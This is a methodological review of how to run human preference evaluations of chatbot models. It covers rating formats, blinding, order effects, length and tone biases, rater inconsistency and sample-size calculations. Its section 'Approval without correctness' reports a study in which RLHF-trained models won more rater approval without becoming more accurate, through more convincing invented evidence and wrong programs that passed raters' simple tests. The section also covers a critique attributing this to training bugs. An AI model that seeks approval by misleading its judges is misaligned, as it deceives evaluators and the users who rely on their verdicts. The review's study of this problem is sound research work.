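The side-by-side display helped most with consistency. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Translators who saw them side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. Marking an error in one translation but missing it in the other creates a false difference between them, which probably explains why the one-at-a-time format produced so few ties.

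All three formats favored the same system in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, both error-marking formats favored one system and the simple preference favored the other slightly, but not significantly. Translators called that pair a tie in 37% of their preference judgments. Song and colleagues conclude that simple preferences are about a third cheaper than one-at-a-time error marking but worse at detecting subtle differences. Their results only partly support this, since the simple preference separated more pairs of systems than either error-marking format. But nobody knows which of those differences are real, and a preference may reflect something other than translation quality.

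Some of the improvement could also come from experience, because the translators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023, for a different purpose, and the side-by-side work in 2024.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested six evaluation methods on responses from four chatbot models, all now superseded. The models had answered a question from a page on the researchers' intranet. The researchers kept the best and worst of 20 responses from each model, eight texts in all. Twenty people judged them, five in each of four formats: pairwise comparison, best-and-worst choice among four texts, a 1-to-5 rating, and a yes-or-no question about whether the text had a given quality. The other two methods were spoken and written comments, which everyone could give.

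GPT-4 came first in every format and Mistral 7B last. Luminous Base came second under pairwise comparison, and Llama 2 came second under the other three formats. With five raters per format, that difference could easily be due to chance, and Popp and colleagues say the study is too small for meaningful comparisons of the models. The selection of texts also affected the result. GPT-4 seldom had the best text, but its worst was better than the others' worst, so it led on average.

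Pairwise comparison took the longest, with sessions averaging 61 minutes, compared with 38 for best-and-worst choice, 33 for yes-or-no questions and 26 for ratings. Three of the five people doing pairwise comparisons found it tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming. The researchers estimate that a properly sized study of the four models would cost about €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons.

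These estimates are a poor guide for most preference evaluations because they rely on effect sizes from five people per format, and the pairwise version compared every text with every other. With 28 pairs and ten qualities, each person in the pairwise version made 280 judgments, whereas those giving ratings made 80. Each comparison took about 13 seconds, while each rating took about 20. Pairwise comparison takes many judgments when many systems must be compared with each other, but a test of one new model against one baseline needs only one pair per prompt.

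### A worked example: judging summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues used both formats for Reddit summaries, on a website they built. For comparisons, raters wrote their interpretations first and used the nine-point slider last. From the slider ratings, the researchers calculated the confidence level above which each rater's choices should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Discarding the less confident judgments made the reward model worse.

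For ratings, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The instructions described three points on each scale:

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | A bit hard to understand because of mistakes or confusing phrasing | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial statement that the post lacks or contradicts | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
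| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important fact needed to understand the situation | All the important information |
| Overall | Terrible | Okay, with room for significant improvement | Excellent |

An extra rule for accuracy limited the score to 5 if the post did not support every statement, however small. This left the meaning of a 6 unclear, and the instructions had to refer confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions. A pilot with a few raters will usually expose a gap like this.

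Unlike the win rate, the ratings showed where the larger model trained on feedback was better. It outscored the models trained only to imitate summaries on all four qualities, most of all on coverage. It received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries. Current models would probably score near the top of this scale, which is a reason to prefer comparisons when both systems are strong.

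### Instructions and criteria

InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a customer asks for something dangerous, for example, the training criteria favor the response that complies, while the final criteria favor the one that declines.

Raters applied the same criteria to both models in each final comparison, so the change did not make the test unfair. Because of the change, though, the win rate measures how well a model trained mainly to be helpful does when other qualities come first. A win under those conditions is somewhat more impressive, because the model was not trained for exactly that test. A loss would have been hard to interpret, because the training might have failed or succeeded at a different goal. The main evaluation also used the raters from training, who may have kept some of their old habits.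 The paper does not report judgments of the same responses under both sets of instructions, so readers cannot tell how much the change mattered. Having raters judge a few hundred pairs both ways would have answered this.

The final instructions also told raters that, when the criteria conflicted, they should favor the more truthful and harmless response unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These rules leave room for judgment, but they let readers see how raters were supposed to choose the better response.

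Some criteria require information that raters don't have. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content. In Popp and colleagues' study, 45% of participants had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they could not know the author's intent. Other participants could not distinguish readability from fluency. Many were initially unsure whether to judge how well a text reproduced the source or how well it answered the question, and some could finish only after a supervisor explained the task.

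Because people rating at home have no supervisor, it is worth watching a few people think aloud as they do the task before launching it, since Popp and colleagues learned much more from conversation than from the comment boxes.

### Hiding which system wrote what

Raters should not know which system produced each response. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured how much this matters in a study of 556 people. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched a literary style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. In each pair, one passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other was written by GPT-4, a leading model when the project began.

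Without authorship labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the labels alone could move the result by almost 14 percentage points, enough to change which passage most people preferred. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that raters favored text labeled as human, even though they could not tell human from AI text when the labels were hidden.

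Blinding has to cover the whole task. Haverals and Martin did not mention AI in the instructions for the unlabeled condition, and they removed stock openings such as "Here is the rewritten version" from GPT-4's text. Designers should also check for responses in which a model names itself, and for file names or loading times that differ between systems.

Some clues to a response's source are part of the response, so removing them changes what raters judge. The citations that the WebGPT researchers stripped out are an example. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, the AI-written answers won 67.4% of comparisons, but raters more often identified the real answers as human, so blinding was evidently incomplete. Researchers can measure how well raters recognize the source by asking them to guess it, but only after they have finished all their comparisons, because raters who have been asked may look for clues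 in later ones.

### Order on the screen

Raters may favor a response because of where it appears. In Wang and colleagues' data, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not identify the cause, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If position caused the whole difference, a model that always appeared second would win about 53% of decided comparisons against an equally good one, which could be mistaken for a real improvement in a large evaluation.

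Randomizing the order of responses for each comparison removes most of the position bias from the win rate, because each model appears in the favored position about half the time. The designer should also record where each response appeared, so that readers can compare a model's win rate in the two positions. A large gap means that many raters were choosing by position, which adds noise and pulls the result toward 50%.

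*FiRE* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, did not test people for position bias, because a rater who sees the same pair again in reverse order may remember it. Showing the two orders to different raters avoids this problem.

The order of the prompts also matters because raters get tired. *Response drift across frontier large language models* involved about 60 hours of rating per person and used a Latin square, a schedule that gives each model an equal share of early and late positions. For a one-hour task, shuffling the prompts separately for each rater is enough.

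### Baseline and sampling settings

A useful baseline is close in quality to the models under test, because improvements then change the win rate more. Ouyang and colleagues chose the demonstration-trained GPT-3 as their common baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising a model's score by half a point increases its win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal baseline, but only from 95% to 97% against a much weaker one.

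If a claim concerns two particular models, raters should compare them directly. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the common baseline, and a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, won 29.8%. From these figures, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% when raters compared the two directly.

Researchers should also try to improve the baseline, because almost any new model will look good against one that nobody has tried to improve. For the GPT-3 baseline in the InstructGPT paper, two of the paper's authors each spent an hour looking for the best introduction, with worked examples, to add to GPT-3's prompts. They used the one that scored highest with their reward model.

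The same goes for sampling settings, which control how a model picks its words. The most important is temperature: at 0, the model always takes the most probable next word, and higher values make its choices more random. Stiennon and colleagues used 0 for every model in their final evaluation because it had worked best in their tests. Other models may do better at higher temperatures, so using one setting for all can be less fair than tuning each with the same effort. Length limits also need checking, because responses cut off mid-sentence will lose for a reason that has little to do with the model.

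Researchers should generate one response per prompt and keep it. If they pick the best of several responses from one system, or regenerate its failures, the win rate depends on that selection as well as on the model. They should also record the model version and the date they generated each response. Popp and colleagues collected their texts over two months and warn that updates may have changed the models in that time.

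### Formatting and conversations

Both responses should appear in the same font and width, with headings and lists displayed as a user would see them. If the website shows raw formatting symbols, responses with many headings will look broken. If all formatting is removed, raters no longer judge the text that users would receive. Instructions can help raters discount differences in form that are irrelevant to the question. Stiennon and colleagues told raters of news summaries to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the human summaries had started as bullet points.

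A single prompt and response may be too short to test a model that people use in conversation. One common alternative is to show raters an existing conversation and have them compare two possible next replies. Both models then start from the same point, which suits a test of small differences between them. But somebody else wrote the earlier turns, so the comparison doesn't show how each model's own mistakes affect the rest of a conversation. The other common method is to have raters hold a separate conversation with each model and compare them at the end. This is closer to real use and suits claims about whole conversations, but the conversations will diverge, and raters' preferences will depend partly on what they happened to ask. A paper should state which method it used, because "preferred in conversation" could mean either.

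### Time and tools for checking facts

A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge how convincing it sounds. WebGPT's regular raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison, while Popp and colleagues' raters spent about 13 seconds. Thirteen seconds is reasonable for eight short texts that raters see repeatedly, but far too short for unfamiliar factual answers. If the median time on a comparison is shorter than the time needed to read both responses, raters are not checking the claims in them.

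Showing two responses together slightly helps raters find errors. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese–English system and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked in the side-by-side display but missed when they saw the translation alone. Raters can use differences between the two texts to decide what to check. This doesn't help when both responses make the same mistake, and a shared mistake has no effect on the win rate even if raters notice it.

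Researchers can also show raters a reference answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, raters saw an expert-validated answer next to each response. A reference answer saves time on factual questions but is riskier for advice or creative writing, where raters may mark down a good response only because it differs from the reference.

### A pairwise task to copy

This version suits a test of one new model against one baseline on requests that raters can understand.

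1. Fix the list of prompts before generating anything. Use prompts that neither system has trained on, from the kind of use that the paper will make claims about.
2. Generate one response per prompt from each system, after tuning both with similar effort. Record the version, date, temperature and length limit, and keep every response.
3. Remove system names and stock openings. Display both responses in the same way, with formatting as users would see it.
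4. Keep the full prompt, and any earlier conversation, visible at the top of the screen. Put the responses side by side as A and B, and choose the sides at random for each rater and prompt.
5. Ask: "Which response better serves the person who wrote this request?" Offer five answers: A is much better, A is slightly better, about equal, B is slightly better, B is much better.
6. Add two separate boxes: "Neither response is acceptable" and "I don't know enough to judge this."
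7. List the criteria in order of importance, and include an example in which two of them conflict. If the training raters had different criteria, say so in the paper.
8. Pay for time and set no countdown. Allow a search engine, and ask raters not to consult a chatbot.
9. Ask for a one-sentence reason for each choice. After the last comparison, ask raters whether they could tell the systems apart, and how.
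10. Save each answer with the rater's code, the positions of the responses and the time taken.
11. Before launch, watch five people do ten comparisons aloud. Fix whatever confuses them, discard their answers, and then leave the task unchanged until the end.

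## What sways raters besides quality

Even careful raters doing a well-designed task may prefer a response for reasons the researchers don't mean to measure. The response may be longer, sound more certain, or argue persuasively for a wrong answer. If one system's responses have such a trait more often, the win rate partly measures the trait. Blinding and random order don't help, because the trait is in the text. Raters also make some choices they wouldn't repeat a few days later, which mostly adds noise and pulls the win rate toward 50%.

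### Length

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length from the start. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and they wanted model summaries to be shorter than 48 tokens. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than the posters had, because raters preferred longer ones.

To estimate how much this had helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to their comparisons. It predicts the preferred summary from the identities of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In the style of the Bradley–Terry formula, this is

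P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ log(L_A / L_B))

where s is the strength of a system, L is the length of its summary, and γ is the weight that raters give to length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero. What remains is the expected win rate for summaries of the same length.

After adjusting for length, the larger feedback-trained model's win rate against the posters' summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only to imitate summaries.

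A fall from 70% to 65% after such an adjustment is a drop of 0.23 in the score gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's summaries were typically 20% longer. Then γ would be about 1.25, and a summary twice as long as an equally good one would win 70% of the time. The formula assumes that doubling the length always has this same effect, which is reasonable between 24 and 48 tokens, but chatbot responses vary far more in length. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters' scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. It is therefore worth plotting quality against length as well. When Stiennon and colleagues did so, the feedback-trained model beat the imitation model at every length.

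### When length is part of quality

Stiennon and colleagues used a similar regression to compare human-written summaries of news articles with the copying baseline, lead-3. Lead-3 averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23 out of 7, while the human summaries averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54. The regression predicted that lead-3 would score 5.68 at 314 characters, so length seemed to explain most of its advantage. However, the regression can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of added content.

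The researchers then read a sample of 143 cases, including 20 in which lead-3 had won by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the human summary omitted one of the article's key points, often because its writer assumed readers would see the headline. Ten of the 20 human summaries contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters thus had good reasons for many of their strongest preferences, and missing content probably explains some of the apparent effect of length.

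Tests with padded text also suggest that people don't reward length for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, exaggerating a feature correlated at −0.12 with the majority's preference, so people leaned slightly against the exaggerated responses.

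People do tend to prefer longer responses, though, when the length hasn't been manipulated. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared responses with the prompt, model and position held fixed, and found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual study, raters judging relevance in Hindi favored the longer response 85.6% of the time. The likeliest way to reconcile these results with the controlled test is that longer responses usually contain more, and raters reward the extra content. But the padding in that test was clumsy, and raters might not notice better padding.

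Stiennon and colleagues also had people improve existing summaries, then asked other raters to compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. Raters preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter, so they could evidently recognize a better summary even when it was the shorter one. The 13-point gap might reflect a preference for length, or it might be easier to improve a summary by adding than by cutting.

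Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, reanalyzed 5,000 of the project's comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label many of the summaries' traits, then ranked the traits by how they fared in the comparisons. Very short summaries did badly, but so did those with invented facts or too much material off the main point. This fits the idea that raters wanted coverage rather than length, but the method can't isolate a cause because it counts every trait of the winning summary as beating every trait of the losing one.

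Whether to adjust for length depends on the claim. If a paper credits a new training method with better responses, readers need to know whether asking for longer responses would have worked as well. Adjustment also makes sense when users have to read on a small screen or in a hurry, since raters don't read under those conditions. But if the longer response includes a step that the user needs, adjusting for length removes part of the improvement. Authors should report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures, as Stiennon and colleagues did. They can also rerun the comparison with the same target length for both systems, which avoids relying on a formula.

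### Confident and complicated wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects raters' ability to spot errors. They asked five models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, adding a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses from 1 to 5 for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

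The table gives the share of responses marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in all but the cautious responses. The gap between crowdworkers and the researchers was 16.1 points with no instruction, 22.3 for authoritative responses and 5.4 for cautious ones. Complexity had a much smaller effect on factual errors, but crowdworkers overlooked a lot of repetition in complex responses.

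The size of the tone effect is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction and admit that they were not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they differed in more than tone. Low pay per item may have contributed to the missed errors. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two responses for a list of faults.

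Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may like responses because they sound confident, or may find good responses more convincing. The experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since authoritative responses scored slightly higher than those written without a hidden instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and raters penalized refusals more than any other fault and much more than factual errors.

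The models in this study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are long out of date. Newer experiments have separated tone from content better. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changed individual words, such as "might" to "definitely", and assigned the tone at random, whether or not the text contained an error. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong turns. When the researchers added hedges to only those turns, acceptance fell to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty had no significant effect, and 13 of those 42 hedges were on correct turns.

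Tone still influences what people accept, at least when they judge one turn at a time. It is less clear how much a confident tone adds to a current model's win rate. The result is also a reason not to strip hedges from responses before showing them to raters. Accurate hedges make a response better because they tell the user what to check.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether preference training leads people to approve more responses without making more of them correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For each task, raters judged the responses the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each response.

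The 35 freelancers who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of similar arguments.

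| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes per question for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote.

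The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only skim the passage and judge the argument. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when checking is impractical, but it is weaker evidence about raters with enough time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, usually too few to contain the answer. The reward models received the question and the argument but none of the passage. The model often lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answer, so training could reward little except sounding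 right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the human study or the other question setting. For programs, they found less severe truncation and would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

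Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check one. Omitting this from the original paper was a serious mistake, because readers assumed the training setup was standard. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But when people judged these particular models, approval still rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, which matters more to anyone running an evaluation. Reporting only approval would have made this look like an improvement.

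### Choices that raters don't repeat

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some judgments are not preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues say researchers should find out whether raters' judgments measure anything before deciding how to combine them.

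| Category | What happens | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude the judgment or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for example because the rater misreads it | Fix the task or screen raters |
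| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be weak | Use it, and preserve real disagreement |

To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether a rater answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its responses in a different order, and when different items involve the same value. Like Liu and colleagues' proposed self-consistency check, these checks can't detect raters who consistently apply a different standard, for example by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive rather than informative.

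Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets with scores out of 100. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. It had 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, and in 20% of those pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the prompt and response were exactly the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

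The proportions don't describe ratings in general, since all 44 cases were included because their scores had changed. The classification also depended partly on the content. A changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another, so it is unsurprising that all the trivial items fell into that category.

In PluriHarms, people score how harmful prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0.

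The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may not be better, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may select strict raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. An evaluation that excludes inconsistent raters should report the win rate with and without them.

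Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most comparisons are easier than this. When one response is clearly better, people will probably choose it again a week later. They also agree that choosing between two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question. Their concern is mainly with ambiguous or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with a rate of 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

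With only 75 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the 68.0% is at least 10 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the other 32% may not be reversals.

Still, even moderate instability matters, because random errors tend to hide a real difference between models rather than create a false one. Suppose that raters have a settled preference on every pair but pick the response they like less 20% of the time. Their choices in two sessions will then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they prefer the new model's response on 70% of prompts, its measured win rate will be only 62%.

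Group results can be stable even when individual raters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that the halves agreed closely, with reliability of at least 0.966. But any bias the raters share would affect both halves, so this agreement can't show whether they responded to what the study meant to measure.

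Raters' explanations of their choices can be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two responses and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. The participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Their original choices may still have been meaningful, since people may forget unfamiliar text once it leaves the screen. Researchers who ask for a reason should therefore keep both responses visible and mark the one the rater chose.

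### Checks to build in

These checks add little to the cost of an evaluation if the researchers plan them before launch.

- **Repeated items:** Show each rater about one pair in ten again, preferably at least a day later, and report how often the choice stays the same. Give separate figures for "much better" and "slightly better".
- **Swapped order:** Reverse the responses in half of the repeats. If choices change more often there than in the other half, position is affecting them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, reversed its repeated pairs after a long delay, and no rating moved by more than one point out of five. It also included pairs of identical responses. In a preference task, a rater who calls one of two identical responses much better is probably not reading them.
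- **Matched lengths:** Recompute the win rate on pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If a model wins 64% of all comparisons but 54% of these, length or something that comes with it probably explains much of the lead. Check that the matched pairs cover similar kinds of prompts, since short factual questions may be overrepresented.
- **Separate factuality ratings:** Have people with enough time and knowledge check a random sample of responses from both systems for errors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, also recommends scoring readability, relevance and faithfulness independently. Use different raters for this, or ask for the overall preference first. Hosking and colleagues found that checking for listed errors made raters' overall scores follow those errors more closely. Include some questions with known answers in the preference task too, and report how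 often raters chose a wrong response over a correct one.

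## How many judgments are needed and how to compute the result

When raters prefer a new model's response in 56 of 100 comparisons, the lead could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives at least 56 heads in 100 tosses about 14% of the time. The number of judgments an evaluation needs depends mostly on the smallest preference the researchers want to detect, and they should set that number before collecting any judgments. If they instead check the result ten times at equal intervals and stop as soon as it is significant, the rate of false positives rises from 5% to about 19%.

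### The sample size for one comparison

The simplest case is one model against one baseline, with each judgment on a different prompt and ties set aside. If raters have no overall preference, each judgment is like a coin toss, and the measured win rate after n judgments has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 0.5/√n. The result is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level if the measured win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

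Now suppose the true win rate is 50% plus δ. The measured rate varies around that value with nearly the same standard error, and it falls more than 1.282 standard errors below it only 10% of the time. The test will therefore detect the preference 90% of the time (its power) if the true rate is 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 1.282) × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

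*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a 56% win rate. Here δ is 0.06, so the evaluation needs about 731 decisive (non-tied) judgments. The table applies the formula to other win rates.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 2 points | 4,910 | 6,580 |
| 53% | 3 points | 2,180 | 2,920 |
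| 55% | 5 points | 785 | 1,050 |
| 56% | 6 points | 545 | 731 |
| 58% | 8 points | 307 | 411 |
| 60% | 10 points | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 20 points | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula gives a slightly higher number than necessary at high win rates, because results there vary less than coin tosses. For a 65% win rate, the formula gives 117 judgments, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges favor their own answers, calculated 114.

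A pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which Lee suggests for estimating the margin, is too small to plan from. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the full study might need anywhere from 66 judgments to many thousands. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would matter to readers and use the pilot to find faults in the task.

An evaluation that is too small also exaggerates the wins it finds. If a model's true win rate is 56%, a test with 100 judgments reaches significance only about one time in five. Significance requires at least 61 wins (with an exact binomial test), so every significant win overstates the true rate by at least five points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned of this problem after reviewing 117 rating-scale human evaluations from a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items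 or fewer.

### A null result is not evidence of equality

Suppose the new model wins 104 of 200 judgments. The 95% interval for its win rate is 45% to 59%, so it could be somewhat worse than the baseline or clearly better. The result is not significant, but a paper can't conclude from this that people like the two models equally, because the evaluation was too small to tell.

To show that two models are about equally good, researchers have to say in advance how small a difference counts as equal, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If they allow five points either way and use a 90% interval, the convention for such tests, they need about 1,080 judgments for a 90% chance of success when the models really are equal. Detecting a five-point preference takes about as many judgments.

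### How close real comparisons are

To see how often margins are this small, Lee analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 points, which 26 judgments would usually be enough to detect, but six pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 10 points. At the median margin of those six, 7.2 points, a pair needs 500 or more judgments. Lee gives that figure for all pairs with margins of at most 10 points, but a pair with a margin of exactly 10 points needs 263.

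The 17.6% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 34 pairs. Close comparisons also seem common elsewhere. On a similar site for code, where voters could run the programs, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of at most 10 points. Some of those pairs had only about ten votes, too few to measure a margin well.

Lee tested a two-stage method for concentrating judgments on the prompts that best separate the models. It samples every type of prompt a little, then uses the remaining judgments on the types with the largest margins. In theory, this helps only if a few types hold most of the difference between the models. If the difference is spread widely, no allocation does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. When Lee replayed past votes, the method did not improve detection on average in Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a curated set of prompts, it raised average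 power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. The final test covers only the selected types, so the win rate applies only to those types.

Lee also suggests using curated prompts from the start. Suppose a model wins 65% of comparisons on hard prompts but only 50% on easy ones that either model can answer. A test on hard prompts alone needs 117 judgments, while an even mix of hard and easy prompts has a win rate of 57.5% and needs 468. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives an example with models that are now obsolete. An LLM judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of requests for movie recommendations, with 30 prompts on each topic.

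Lee's data support this argument less firmly than Lee claims. With 50 judgments per pair, the median MT-Bench comparison was 6.6 standard errors from 50%, against 3.9 in Chatbot Arena. But across all well-sampled pairs, the median margin was smaller in MT-Bench (28.5 points against 32.1), and small margins were about as common (3 of 15 pairs). Lee also reports that, for pairs of models that appear in both datasets, results varied 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. But almost every Chatbot Arena prompt had a single vote, so the measured variation between prompts includes disagreement between voters.

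Curation also makes the prompts less realistic. A large win on hard programming prompts is weak evidence that a model will better serve users who mostly want movie recommendations. Curated prompts do suit a researcher who wants to know whether a change in training had any effect.

### Several ratings of one prompt

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, which is false if several people rate the same prompt. Suppose three raters judge each of 200 prompts, and the new model wins 56% of the 600 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be

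0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 600)

or 52.0% to 60.0%. But if one response contains an obvious mistake, all three raters will probably vote against it. The second and third votes then reveal little about how the model does on other prompts.

The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

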